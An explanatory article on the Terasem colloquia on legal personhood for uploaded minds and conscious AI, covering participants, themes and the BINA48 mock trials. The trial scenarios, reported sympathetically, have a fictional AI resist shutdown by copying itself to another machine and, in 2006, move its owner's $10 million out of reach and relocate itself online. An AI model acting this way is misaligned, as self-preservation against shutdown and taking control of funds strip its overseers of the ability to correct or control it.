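# The Terasem colloquia on the legal personhood of uploaded minds and conscious AI

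## What were the Terasem colloquia, and who took part?

The Terasem colloquia are meetings that began in 2005 to discuss the legal position of beings whom the law does not yet recognise as persons: conscious software, human minds copied into computers, and people revived after years of freezing. The Terasem Movement, a charity in Melbourne Beach, Florida, organised them each year on 10 December, International Human Rights Day. Lawyers, philosophers, AI developers and supporters of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) gave lectures, and in some years they also staged a mock trial. The meetings continue by video call but now cover little law. Most of the record comes from Terasem's own journal and announcements.

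### Martine Rothblatt and the Terasem Movement

Martine Rothblatt, an American lawyer and entrepreneur who had made her career in satellites, founded the movement with her wife, Bina, and endowed it. According to the organiser's own account of her, carried in the Kurzweil Library's *Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (2012), she co-founded PanAmSat, the first non-governmental system for international satellite communications, and launched the vehicle-tracking company Geostar and the satellite radio companies WorldSpace and Sirius. In 1996 she formed United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company with approved treatments for lung disease. She also led the International Bar Association's effort to give the United Nations a draft treaty on the human genome. She concluded from this work that new technologies meet resistance, which should be overcome with public information and reasonable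 regulation.

Terasem's stated purpose is to teach the public that greatly extending human life is both practical and necessary. It has backed two technologies for doing so, atomic-scale manufacturing and what it calls "personal cyberconsciousness", in which a person stores thoughts, memories and opinions in a digital "mindfile" that future software would use to run a conscious copy. The movement also has a religious side, with a book of doctrine, *The Truths of Terasem*, and monthly gatherings of "joiners". Giulio Prisco, a writer who joined in 2011 and has helped to run the colloquia since 2020, describes both sides in *Terasem*, on his website Turing Church.

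The colloquia grew out of a mock hearing at the International Bar Association's 2003 meeting in San Francisco, in which a fictional conscious computer named BINA48 sued to stop its owner from switching it off. BINA48 is also the name of a talking robot head, modelled on Bina Rothblatt, that Hanson Robotics built and released in 2010. The documented mock trials ran from 2003 to 2006, so the robot played no part in them.

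### The terms

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. *Out of the Chinese Room, Into the Courtroom* (2011), the printed version of a talk that the law student Elizabeth McClellan gave at the 2010 colloquium, calls a legal person "a right-and-duty bearing unit". Human beings and corporations qualify, but animals do not, because the law classes them as property. Legal personhood is therefore a status that legislatures and courts confer, and participants in the colloquia discussed who should receive it next.

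An uploaded mind is a person's mind transferred to or reproduced in software. Biostasis usually means the preservation of a body or brain by extreme cold. Rothblatt (2007), in *Why Transbemans in Biostasis are Alive*, defined it more broadly as a "virtually complete and intentionally reversible arrest of biological processes". She counted psychological processes as biological, so her definition included anyone whose mind survived in a computer after the brain had died. A later call for papers, the Kurzweil Library's *7th Annual colloquium on the law of futuristic persons* (2011), distinguished "cryonic biostasis", for the frozen body, from "cybernetic biostasis", for the archived mind. The term matters in law because a person in biostasis is considered paused, and so might keep the property and standing in court that a dead person loses.

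Rothblatt coined the word "transbeman", and speakers defined it differently. In her 2006 lecture she used it for "a being desirous of human rights but not conventionally considered so eligible", and for anyone who identified with such beings. The philosopher Max More's definition is the easiest to use. For More (2008), a transbeman claims the rights and obligations of a human but is "beyond accepted notions of legal personhood". His examples were people revived from cryonic suspension, AIs, uploaded minds, duplicates and travellers leaving a *Star Trek* teleporter. The definition in Terasem's press release for the same meeting, published as *International Human Rights Day and the Terasem Colloquium* (2007) on the Women's Bioethics Blog, was narrower: "a bio-electronic human transitioning between flesh and computerized substrate". More's definition fits the lectures better. The press release's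 wording excludes an AI that was never human, such as the plaintiff in Terasem's own mock trial.

### Three titles in four years

The first meeting was the Colloquium on the Law of Transhuman Persons. In her opening lecture, which Terasem printed in the first issue of *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2006), Rothblatt compared several meanings of "transhuman". Some were based on a being's form, such as a greatly enhanced body or mind, while Terasem's own was based on attitude and included anyone receptive to life beyond biology. She called this looseness a "constructive ambiguity". Her model for starting early was the yearly colloquia on space law, which began in 1958.

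By December 2006 the title had become the Law of Transbeman Persons, and it remained so in 2007. More explained that the new word fits a self-aware AI better, because "transhuman" suggests somebody who began as a human and became something else, and a self-aware AI did not. The 2008 meeting was the Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons, and the series kept that title at least until 2015. Terasem seems to have given no public reason for this second change. The two terms overlapped for a while. The editor's introduction to a 2007 lecture, printed as Rothblatt (2009), refers to "transbemans or futuristic persons", and Rothblatt still used "transbemans" in the title of her 2008 talk.

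### The Florida meetings, 2005 to 2008

Terasem held the first four colloquia at its premises in Melbourne Beach, on Florida's Space Coast. According to the 2007 press release, each speaker had 15 to 20 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of discussion, and the public could listen and ask questions on a free telephone line from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. or follow a live blog. Terasem archived the talks online, and the journal published edited versions, often a year or more later. Rothblatt was the journal's editor-in-chief, and Loraine Rhodes, who organised the meetings, was its managing editor.

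The 2005 speakers came from law and computing. John Dedon, a trusts and estates lawyer from Fairfax, Virginia, discussed how a couple might keep their money safe while they were frozen. Peter Voss of the company Adaptive AI spoke on the legal implications of software that learns. Terasem printed more of the lectures in the journal's second issue, including those by Sebastian Sethe, a research student in law at the University of Sheffield, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI beneficial. The issue also has a paper by the attorney Christopher Sega on the rights of revived patients.

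Lawyers were more prominent in 2006. David Calverley, an attorney in private practice, discussed artificial intelligence as a legal person (Calverley 2007). Peter Langrock was one of the few participants who had helped write model statutes, having worked on the committees behind the American ones on organ donation and the definition of death. His view in *Uniform Laws* was that "the law is a follower" in scientific matters, which is hard to reconcile with Rothblatt's plan to settle the law before the technology arrived. Gene Natale, a lawyer, judged the mock trial. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, an Israeli political scientist, wrote on ancient legal codes, and his paper appeared in the same 2007 issue of the journal as Natale's decision.

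Most of the speakers on the 2007 programme were academics. Besides More, they included David Koepsell, a philosopher and lawyer then at Yale's bioethics centre; Linda MacDonald-Glenn, a professor with a law degree; and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist at the National Science Foundation. Koepsell (2008) drew on his work in formal ontology, the systematic classification of what exists. MacDonald-Glenn (2008) looked for common ground between personhood and property. Bainbridge spoke about the rights of avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds. Bainbridge (2008) expected some avatars to become "second selves" that would carry on a person's values after death. Terasem also announced Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer from MIT, as a speaker, and later published a piece by him on his book *The Emotion Machine*.

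For 2008 there is a second witness. Michael Anissimov, a futurist blogger and fundraiser for the Lifeboat Foundation, summarised the whole day in *Michael Anissimov reports from Colloquium on the Law of Futuristic Persons* (2008). These were the main speakers he heard:

- Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, who read from his new book on teaching morality to machines
- Steve Mann, an engineering professor, who wore a computerised eyepiece and gave the keynote on his troubles as a "partial cyborg"
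- Michael Perry, a writer and patient caretaker at Alcor, the Arizona cryonics organisation
- Wesley Du Charme, a psychologist, who proposed a scored checklist for personhood
- Dedon, Natale, Rhodes and Rothblatt, all of them regulars, and the cryonics advocate Rudi Hoffman

Anissimov wrote that the Rothblatts "covered all our expenses" and put their guests up in a hotel on the beach, so he was not an independent reporter. He also typed in haste, misspelling Dedon as "Didon" and, at one point, Natale as "Vitale". Still, he recorded disagreement. When Natale proposed that artificial persons should have no right to vote, hold office, bear arms or reproduce, the audience objected, and the argument ended only because the next speaker was due.

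Several participants had a personal stake in the answers. Perry's job was to care for frozen patients. The legal standing of people in biostasis bore on Du Charme's own future. He died of cancer in April 2010 and became Alcor's ninety-fourth patient, according to the editor's note to DuCharme (2010).

### The July workshops

From 2005, Terasem ran a companion series, the Workshops on Geoethical Nanotechnology, every 20 July, the anniversary of the first Moon landing. Nanotechnology here meant machines that could build objects atom by atom, and "geoethical" described the conditions under which people should develop it. Terasem's short version of these conditions, given in Nanowerk's *Geoethical nanotechnology workshop to explore downloading human minds* (2007), required the techniques to pass through a "consensual review, approval and audit process". The 2005 version went further and called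 for a global regulatory framework.

In her lecture at the first workshop, Rothblatt explained why she wanted a new standard. The Foresight Institute, an early nanotechnology organisation, already had guidelines with scorecards that professionals, companies and governments could use to rate themselves from zero to five. Rothblatt objected that the guidelines included no instructions on what to do with the score. She asked whether they were as tough as a walnut shell or would crack like an eggshell on contact with real technology.

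The first workshop drew better-known people than the first colloquium. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, listed them in *July 20, 2005 Terasem talks webcast* (2005). They included the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, the Nobel laureate Barry Blumberg, IEET's director James Hughes, and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The programme also included Wrye Sententia, who campaigned for "cognitive liberty", and Natasha Vita-More, president of the transhumanist Extropy Institute.

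The workshops dealt mostly with medicine, materials and space, but they touched on the colloquia's subject at least twice. The 2007 workshop was about downloading minds into "bio-nano bodies", which Terasem thought essential for interstellar travel. Its outside speakers were scientists, including Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, and Julia Polak, who worked on tissue engineering at Imperial College London. The 2011 workshop was about prostheses, transplants and nanotechnology inside the body. According to Prisco (2011), in *7th Terasem Workshop on Geoethical Nanotechnology in Second Life*, the closing discussion was mainly about future AIs, their civil rights and the threat they might pose to biological humans. Prisco and Rothblatt both regarded such AIs as part of the human species, so they saw no division between "us" and "them".

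### From Florida to Second Life and Zoom

By December 2010 the colloquium had moved to Second Life, an online virtual world where people meet through avatars. Terasem had an island there with an amphitheatre, and it limited attendance to fifty people in 2012. Anyone could propose a talk for the 2011 meeting by sending a title and a 100-word abstract. The event had shrunk from a full day to three hours.

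The mix of speakers changed too. McClellan was a second-year law student when she spoke in 2010. The speakers IEET announced for 2015 included Zoltan Istvan, who was running for US president as a transhumanist, and Jack Sarfatti, a maverick physicist. David Wood, the chair of London Futurists, also spoke that year, on possible lessons for future rights from the regulation of genome editing.

It is unclear whether a colloquium on futuristic persons took place every year from 2016 to 2019. Terasem's list of past colloquia begins in December 2020, with a note that the organisers are still restoring older archives, and the contents page of its *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* shows no volume between 2014 and 2020.

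Since 2020 the two series have shared one name. A Terasem Colloquium meets on Zoom each December and, from 2021, each July.

| Year | July theme | December theme |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | Space expansion, emerging technologies and human rights |
| 2021 | Spaceflight, geopolitics and spiritual implications | Consciousness, and how to preserve it after death |
| 2022 | Cultural, philosophical and spiritual aspects of spaceflight | Fifty years since astronauts were last on the Moon |
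| 2023 | Long-term human expansion into space | AI and machine consciousness |
| 2024 | Optimistic futurisms, old and new | AI and cyberconsciousness, with a focus on spiritual implications |
| 2025 | Should humans or AI colonise space? | Where AI is, and where it is going |
| 2026 | A "better Spaceflight Revolution" | |

The July workshops had always marked the Moon landing, so their space themes are not a sharp departure. At the 2009 workshop Rothblatt told her audience that "we must get religiously fanatic about galactic colonization". The December column shows the change more clearly. Minds in machines remain a frequent subject there, and the 2023 speakers included Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had said that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. But only the 2020 theme mentions rights, and none mentions law or personhood. The 2020 and 2021 meetings still fell on Human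 Rights Day, but in 2022 Terasem chose 14 December, the anniversary of the day the last astronauts left the Moon, and it kept that date for the next three years.

The latest meeting on record took place on 20 July 2026, and its theme came from Bainbridge's 1976 book on the origins of spaceflight. The programme lists Bainbridge as the first speaker after Prisco's introduction (Terasem, 2026). He had spoken on the rights of avatars in 2007. The July 2026 issue of Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026) opens with an AI-generated summary of the December 2025 talks, whereas the early issues carried the lectures themselves. The copyright holder has also changed, from Terasem Movement, Inc. to Terasem Movement Transreligion, Inc.

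## What did the BINA48 mock trials argue, and how were they decided?

No judge in the three documented mock trials held that BINA48 was a legal person. In 2003 the judge refused BINA48's request for protection, in 2005 two judges disagreed, and in 2006 the judge postponed his decision until experts had examined it. The facts of the cases and the appeals between them were invented. But the lawyers were real and argued from actual statutes and precedents, so the hearings give some idea of where American law would obstruct a conscious computer. An outside reporter covered the first hearing. The record of the other two comes from Terasem, mostly as edited briefs in its journal.

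### Standing and preliminary injunctions

The first two cases depended on standing, the right to bring a claim before a court. In the federal courts, a claimant needs an injury that the law recognises, that the defendant caused, and that a favourable ruling would probably put right. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which the lawyer opposing BINA48 cited in 2005. A computer has trouble meeting the first requirement because, if the law regards it as property, damage to it is an injury to its owner.

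In its 2003 petition, BINA48 asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until a full trial. It argued that the harm was imminent, that money could not make up for a lost lifetime of awareness, that it would probably win at trial, and that delay would do the owner little harm because the computer was still doing its job.

### San Francisco, 2003

The story began with an email from BINA48, a computer, to several attorneys. The Exabit Corporation, which claimed to own BINA48, planned to disconnect it and change its hardware and software so much that it would no longer have the same personality. "I love every day that I live," BINA48 wrote. Exabit had trained it to answer customer-service calls, empathise with callers and pass for human. BINA48 could pay a lawyer because it moonlighted as a researcher for Google Answers, a paid question-answering service,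 and had saved more than $10,000.

The computer's name stands for "Breakthrough Intelligence via Neural Architecture, 48 exaflops per second". An exaflop is 10^18 calculations per second. Ray Kurzweil put the human brain at "about 20 million billion calculations per second", or 0.02 exaflops, according to danq.me's *Man And The Machines* (2004). By that estimate, BINA48 had the calculating power of 2,400 human brains. Terasem was not consistent about the computer's speed. Rosellini (2007), the printed brief of the lawyer who opposed BINA48 in 2006, gives Exabit's machines "1018 Flops", evidently 10^18 with the superscript lost, which would equal 50 brains. Neither figure helps much with the legal question, since a very fast computer need not be conscious.

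Martine Rothblatt argued for BINA48 on 16 September 2003, at the International Bar Association's conference. She said that Exabit had designed the computer to think autonomously and to communicate normally with people. Her main claim was battery, meaning intentional harmful contact with another person's body. On this view, cutting the power to a conscious computer is like withdrawing life support from a patient. Her alternative claims were intentional infliction of emotional distress and cruelty to animals. The cruelty claim required the court to accept less, because an animal can suffer without being a person. But it would not have solved the problem of standing, because the state enforces cruelty laws and the animal cannot sue.

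Rothblatt pointed out that the law had not always limited standing to human beings. She also relied on Supreme Court Justice William Douglas, who had suggested that inanimate objects might have standing in environmental cases. He wrote this in his dissent in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), so it did not bind any court.

The company's lawyer replied that a computer can only simulate feelings. The Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, reported the following week that audience members acted as the jury and sided with the computer. Joseph McMenamin, a practising lawyer who played the judge, set the verdict aside. A judge in an American court could have done the same, because judges decide on injunctions and a jury's vote on one is only advisory.

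McMenamin decided the case on standing, in reasoning that Fonseca-Klein's *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48, (MD Ala. 2006)* later quoted at length. He did not think that standing "was in fact created by the legislature", and he doubted that a court could create it alone, so he did not have to decide whether BINA48 was conscious. He stayed his order so that BINA48's lawyer could appeal.

Rothblatt's side treated the stay as a temporary victory, and the Law Gazette also reported that the company could not turn the computer off during the appeal. In a real court, staying a refusal would not have stopped the company, because a stay only suspends an order. To protect BINA48, McMenamin would have had to grant a separate injunction pending appeal, giving temporary relief to a plaintiff who, in his view, had no right to be in court.

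### Melbourne Beach, 2005

Terasem continued the story at its first colloquium, on 10 December 2005. In the new scenario, the California Supreme Court had rejected BINA48's appeal. The computer had learned from internet phone calls that Exabit was about to decommission it, so it copied itself to an identical Exabit machine in Florida, displacing the standby software there. It had also worked harder for Google Answers and now had $88,000 for legal fees. Rothblatt again represented BINA48, before an imaginary federal court in Florida with two judges, David Silverman and Anthony Dutton. Susan Fonseca-Klein, a San Francisco attorney, represented Exabit.

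Rothblatt argued that a federal court could hear the case because the parties came from different states, now that BINA48 had moved to Florida, and because the case raised a constitutional question. She said Exabit was enslaving BINA48 in violation of the Thirteenth Amendment. She also cited the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection, and asked the court not to allow racial discrimination against BINA48 "based on her substrate", that is, because its mind ran on a computer.

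The Thirteenth Amendment suited her case better because it applies to private owners, such as the company Exabit, whereas the Fourteenth restrains state governments. She cited *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could use the Thirteenth Amendment to outlaw racial discrimination by private sellers of property. But both amendments protect persons, so she still had to show that BINA48 was a person.

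Her alternative avoided that problem because a corporation can sue. She said that Terasem and three of its members had incorporated BINA48 under Florida law earlier that year. Fonseca-Klein denied that a computer could incorporate itself and asked for strict proof, but did not contest the point at the hearing. The judges' printed opinions do not mention it.

Fonseca-Klein responded mainly that BINA48 was property. Exabit had designed and built it, held the patents and trademarks, and had trade secrets in the program. No court or statute had ever called the computer a person or a citizen. Without citizenship, it could not rely on the parties being from different states. She also argued that the California courts had already decided the same claims between the same parties, and that the federal court should respect their rulings.

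Parts of this defence conflicted. An earlier judgment binds the parties to it, but Fonseca-Klein argued that BINA48 could not be a party to anything. She also asked the court to make BINA48 pay compensatory and punitive damages and Exabit's legal fees, although property cannot owe damages. If Exabit owned the computer outright, it presumably owned the $88,000 too.

Both lawyers made concessions at the hearing. Rothblatt accepted that BINA48 would lose nothing from a day without power. This weakened the comparison with death, because a shutdown that Exabit could reverse the next morning is more like anaesthesia. Her better argument was that the planned changes to the hardware and software would have destroyed the personality even if the power came back on.

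The copy in Florida caused Rothblatt a similar difficulty. BINA48's move had helped her reach a federal court, but if the same mind was now running in Florida, the shutdown in California might harm nobody. Fonseca-Klein noted this tension in her brief, writing that it was unclear where BINA48 was "located". Rothblatt could answer that Exabit also owned the Florida machine and could turn it off next.

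Rothblatt also conceded that no objective test of consciousness exists. Fonseca-Klein conceded that her case would fail if someone proved that BINA48 was conscious. She did not need to concede this, because her strongest argument was that no law gave a computer standing, and proof of consciousness would not have changed the law.

Three colloquium speakers also intervened. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the question of custody, Peter Voss raised the burden of proof, and Sebastian Sethe asked whether the harm would be irreparable. Voss's point mattered most to the result, because if no test for consciousness exists, whichever side has to prove its case will lose.

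"Not knowing for sure whether this is a person of consciousness", Dutton gave the computer the benefit of the doubt and would have granted the injunction. His one condition was that Exabit could ask the court for a temporary shut-off at an agreed time if it had evidence that BINA48 was breaking the law or deliberately harming the business. This is sensible, since wrongly allowing a shut-off might kill somebody, while wrongly preventing one would cost a company some money. Dutton does not explain in his printed reasons how BINA48 had standing to ask for the injunction.

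Silverman would deny standing because he thought existing law left him no choice. The computer's supporters could not expect to win in court without "a change in the consciousness of flesh and blood voting people" large enough to alter the law. That would take a national debate, which had to include people who found the idea "an abomination to the moral order". He was not hostile to the claim, and he suggested that the hearing might begin that debate.

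The judges agreed only that an appeal court should settle the matter. With one vote on each side, there was no majority for an injunction, so BINA48 did not get one, but there was no majority for Silverman's view of standing either. Terasem's journal printed the result as "petition denied" and labelled Dutton's opinion a dissent. In her brief for the 2006 trial, Fonseca-Klein introduced Silverman's opinion with the words "Speaking for the Court", even though in the passage she quoted he says that he and Dutton "disagreed on the ultimate outcome". Natale (2007), the judge's printed decision in the 2006 case, correctly describes the court as "split".

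### Fairfax v. BINA48, 2006

At the second colloquium, on 10 December 2006, BINA48 was the defendant. The plaintiff, played by a member of Terasem's IT staff, was Charlie Fairfax, an Alabama veteran who had lost his right arm in a foreign war. Fairfax had bought BINA48 from Exabit in 2004. He used it and BrainGate, a system that lets people control devices with brain signals, to play EverQuest, an online role-playing game. After six months he had 200,000 points, which he sold in an online auction for $10 million.

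On 24 March 2006 Fairfax threatened to unplug the computer. He claimed that BINA48 then moved the $10 million to an account he could not reach. BINA48 also transferred itself to online storage, and Fairfax sued it in an Alabama state court for breach of contract. These events conflict with the earlier story, in which Exabit still claimed to own BINA48 in December 2005, so Terasem seems to have cared more about finding a new legal question than about consistency.

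The question was whether a court could make a computer answer a lawsuit. Will Rosellini, representing Fairfax, treated this mainly as a question of where BINA48 was located. A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant, and a defendant from outside the state must have had "minimum contacts" with the state. Rosellini relied on *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which the Supreme Court let a Californian entertainer sue a reporter and an editor in California over an article they had produced in Florida, because they had aimed it at California and knew the harm would be felt there. He argued that BINA48 likewise had no physical presence in Alabama but had done all its damage there. Fairfax had earned the money in the state, and his hardware and BrainGate system were both there. The argument works if BINA48 is a person living elsewhere, which Rosellini assumed.

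Fonseca-Klein had changed sides and now represented the computer. Her first defence was much the same argument she had used against it a year earlier. She wrote that owners and manufacturers get sued, not their technology, and that Alabama law would not require laptops, BlackBerry phones or "even your pet hamster" to defend themselves. She also argued that there was no contract, because Fairfax and BINA48 had never agreed on anything, and that Alabama's rule on out-of-state defendants covered only a "person or entity". Under the state's code, a person was either a human being or a corporation.

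A defendant must have been able to foresee a lawsuit, and Fonseca-Klein also argued that BINA48 could not have expected a court to summon it after the courts had twice turned it away. Her argument about retroactive law was weaker. She said that treating BINA48 as a party would apply a new rule to past conduct, but she admitted that the constitutional ban she cited mainly concerns criminal law.

The brief's best argument is that Fairfax "cannot have it both ways". If BINA48 was his property, he could not sue it. If it was a legal entity, he had kept it as a slave, paid it nothing for its work and threatened to kill it, and a court should not help a plaintiff who had behaved like that. Fonseca-Klein insisted that the right to sue and the duty to answer a suit go together. The argument does not quite prove that Fairfax should lose, because a person who has been badly treated can still owe somebody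 $10 million. The usual remedy would be to let BINA48 sue for its wages in the same case. The defence was also risky for BINA48, because the court could have ruled in its favour on the ground that it was property.

The judge, Gene Natale, would neither dismiss the case, which might deprive Fairfax of his only remedy, nor let it go ahead, which might be against BINA48's interests. He read the complaint generously and found possible claims for theft and fraud as well as breach of contract. He also thought the computer was "striking back" at the legal system after two refusals.

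Natale used tax law to argue that BINA48 could be a party to a lawsuit. Alabama's revenue code defines a person to include "any other entity of any kind", and Natale relied on dictionaries for the meaning of "entity". Under that definition, Natale argued, the state could sue BINA48 for unpaid taxes, and the computer could not avoid the suit by saying it was property. Natale reasoned that if it could be a party to a tax case, it could be a party to other cases too. That step is doubtful because legislatures often define a word broadly for one purpose, and the general definition in the state's code, which Fonseca-Klein had cited, is narrower.

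The judge still could not tell whether BINA48 was conscious, or whether it was competent to help with its own defence, so he said he would appoint three experts in artificial intelligence to examine it. Each side could also hire experts, the parties would exchange reports, and the court would hold another hearing. If BINA48 failed on either point, he would dismiss the case and leave Fairfax to find another remedy. If it passed on both, it would have to defend itself, and it could file counterclaims and bring other parties into the case. For this purpose he would treat it as a "quasi-person", which he defined as "not a real person, but sufficiently similar in relevant ways for jurisdictional purposes".

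The proposal was new in the series. McMenamin and Silverman had treated BINA48's status as a matter for legislators and voters, whatever the truth about its mind. Natale made the status depend on evidence about its mind, and he thought a court could act on its findings without waiting for a statute. The status he offered would have let BINA48 take part in only one lawsuit, and it would not have stopped anybody from switching the computer off.

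But his two conditions are hard to defend. Corporations are sued every day though they are not conscious, so consciousness is an odd requirement for a defendant. The competence test resembles the one for criminal trials, but in a civil case a court normally appoints a guardian for a defendant who cannot take part, and the case continues. Natale also gave the experts no standard for recognising consciousness, although Rothblatt had conceded a year earlier that no objective test existed. The experts could therefore have examined BINA48 and each reached a different conclusion.

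It is unclear whether anyone carried out the examination. The journal's account of the case ends with judgment stayed until the experts report. When Terasem printed Natale's decision in the third quarter of 2007, the experts' appointment was still described as a future event, and no report from them or later hearing in the case is known.

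## On what grounds could an uploaded mind or conscious software be a legal person?

Speakers at the colloquia proposed four main grounds for legal personhood: an uploaded mind might continue a person who already had rights, software might form intentions as humans do, a state might charter software as a corporation, or software might have enough of the features that people look for in a person. Continuity is the strongest ground for an uploaded mind, but it doesn't apply to an AI that was never human. Any software could be chartered as a corporation, conscious or not, but this would protect a conscious mind poorly.

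### Continuity and the definition of death

In her opening lecture in 2005, which Terasem printed the following year, Rothblatt proposed asking whether the information in the person's mind is still organised, whether the entity is conscious and, if so, what rights it has. The first question replaces heart death and brain death with "information theory death", under which people die only when the information that made up their minds is gone. Rothblatt thought this was a fairly small change because the law had already moved from heart death to brain death.

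For the second question, she borrowed from Justice Potter Stewart, who could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. She suggested that communities might need their own standards for recognising consciousness. But the same uploaded mind might then be judged conscious in San Francisco and not in Alabama, and relying on local opinion would give an unpopular minority little protection.

The American model statute recognises death when breathing and circulation have irreversibly stopped, or when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning. In her 2006 lecture, Rothblatt asked whether somebody whose brain functions had moved to a computer before the brain died was still alive, since those functions had not ceased. She expected lawyers and doctors to raise two objections. The first was that the statute defers to accepted medical standards, and doctors do not accept that anybody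 can come back from biostasis. The second was that the statute was also meant to ensure that organ donors were dead. A single successful revival would answer the first objection, but overcoming the second would require a new statute.

Cryonicists have a practical reason to be wary of new definitions of death. Staff can start freezing a patient only after legal death, and waiting for brain death would damage the brain, so Perry (2009) wanted to keep the heartbeat test. Perry described Arlene Fried, who had a brain tumour and stopped eating and drinking in 1990 so that Alcor could freeze her while her brain was intact. She died after about 12 days. Taking drugs would have been quicker, but a suicide normally leads to an autopsy. Under an information-based definition, a well-preserved patient would not be dead. The law would then have to permit freezing as a medical procedure on a living person,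 or the staff might face a murder charge.

The speakers also disagreed about whether frozen patients have any brain activity. According to Anissimov, Dedon told the 2008 meeting that they keep some and so might qualify as persons. Perry, who looked after such patients, said at the same meeting that no device would detect brain waves in them, "despite any rumors you may have heard".

Dedon's trusts are the proposal closest to existing law, because they do not require anyone to decide that a frozen person is alive. In his example, a fictional couple, Mr and Mrs Cryonic, put their money into a dynasty trust, which can last for generations in states such as South Dakota, Delaware and Alaska. A financial institution manages the money, and a law or accounting firm, the "trust protector", acts in the couple's place. The protector can replace the manager, move the trust to a state with more favorable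 laws, check that Alcor is solvent, and decide when the revived couple can handle their own affairs.

The protector would have great power over clients who cannot complain, perhaps for centuries. An annual percentage fee would also give the protector a reason to keep the trust going, so Dedon suggested a bonus when the patient is revived. A trust covers only property. To preserve the rest of a patient's legal identity, Loraine Rhodes proposed a separate certificate for "reversible cessation of life" and a suffix on the Social Security number, B during biostasis and R after revival.

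### The rule for copies

Uploaded minds, unlike frozen bodies, are easy to copy, which raises the question of whether the copies are one legal person or several. Rothblatt's "modest legal proposal" in 2008 was that copies of a mind are the same mind until somebody proves otherwise. They would share one legal identity and one vote.

A copy that wanted its own identity would have to pass a version of the "real life test", which psychologists had used to decide whether a patient sincerely wanted sex-change surgery. In *Mindclone Technoselves*, Rothblatt (2013) defined the test as living for a year according to a belief about oneself and persuading one or two mental health professionals in regular interviews. In the 2008 version, the copy might have to convince two "cyber-psychologists", after which a judge could issue an order of "cyberbirth". Alternatively, the copy would go from having no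 legal status to being a citizen through an immigration process lasting several years.

Suppose Anna uploads her mind on 1 January and goes on living. Under this rule there is still one Anna, with one vote and one bank account. If she makes 1,000 copies before an election, she gains no votes, which is the rule's main attraction. But if the upload signs a lease, Anna presumably owes the rent. If it commits fraud, it is unclear whom the court should punish.

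The rule works worst when Anna and the upload fall out. If Anna deletes the upload in February, she has legally destroyed only part of herself. The upload needs protection from her from the first day, but it cannot get a separate identity for at least a year. It is better off if Anna's body dies, because the legal person has then survived and the upload keeps the house, even if Anna's children object.

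In the lecture, Rothblatt replied to two criticisms of the process, though neither reply helps a copy that is still going through it. She answered the complaint that it was slow by saying that growing up and naturalisation are slow too. She admitted that some unsuitable copies would pass, but said that many incompetent people are already citizens and that professional standards for cyber-psychologists would reduce the errors.

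The psychologists would also need to know which differences count. A year earlier, More (2008) had suggested that how central a trait is to someone's identity depends on how many other traits rely on it, how hard it is to change, its social effects, and how much the person cares about it. A taste for vanilla coffee, for example, is usually peripheral. He thought earlier discussions had put too much weight on memory. This matters in Anna's case because after a year, she and the upload would still share almost all their memories, even if they now wanted quite different lives.

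In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) applied the rule to people who come back in several forms, perhaps in bodies that look different or with no body at all. She considered the objection that the versions would soon have separate experiences and become separate people. She answered that a single brain also contains conflicting feelings, and somebody who is "of two minds" is still one person. This argument is persuasive for versions that keep exchanging memories. It is less persuasive for versions that don't, because each would know no more about the other's recent experiences than a sibling would.

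Rothblatt proposed a "no fault" separation, modelled on divorce, for versions of a person that wanted to part. One version could start it against another, but she did not say how to divide the property. She also offered a choice of a new birth certificate, a "beingness certificate", or the retroactive cancellation of the death certificate. She thought the choice should not affect how the law treats multiple versions. However, cancelling a death certificate would call the inheritance into question, whereas a new birth certificate would probably let the heirs keep the estate and leave the revived person with nothing.

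### Intention

An AI that was never human needs another ground, and Calverley (2007) looked for one in how the law judges conduct. He used "human" only for *Homo sapiens* and "person" for a status that the law creates. He noted that the Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask before it meant the actor.

Calverley argued that the law relies on folk psychology, the everyday assumption that people form beliefs and desires and act on them. To act intentionally, someone must also have the necessary skill and know what they are doing. A man who jumps off a bridge to fly to the moon has the belief and the desire but not the skill. Calverley saw no theoretical reason why a machine that met all these conditions could not be a legal person. The philosopher Peter French had already argued that corporations meet them.

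The main objection is that software may only behave as if it knew things. Calverley took this objection from the law professor Lawrence Solum, whose *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) discussed the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room". In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by looking up the shapes of the characters in an English rule book. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he does not. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

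Solum responded by asking what practical difference the missing understanding would make in a particular legal case, such as an attempt to appoint an AI as a trustee. He suspected that judges and juries would be "rather impatient" with the metaphysics. Calverley agreed that the law needs only functional consciousness, which means having the right abilities, and not phenomenal consciousness, which means that having them feels like something.

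That works for a trustee, because the beneficiaries need somebody competent, whatever the trustee feels. It works less well for BINA48, which asked for protection from death, because switching off a computer seems to wrong it only if it has any experience to lose.

Intention is not enough for legal personhood under present law either. Calverley repeated Daniel Dennett's story about a dog that barked at the front door until its owner got up, then took the owner's warm chair. The dog had a desire, a belief about its owner and a successful plan, but it was still property. Calverley treated intention as one factor among several, along with autonomy, self-awareness and sentience.

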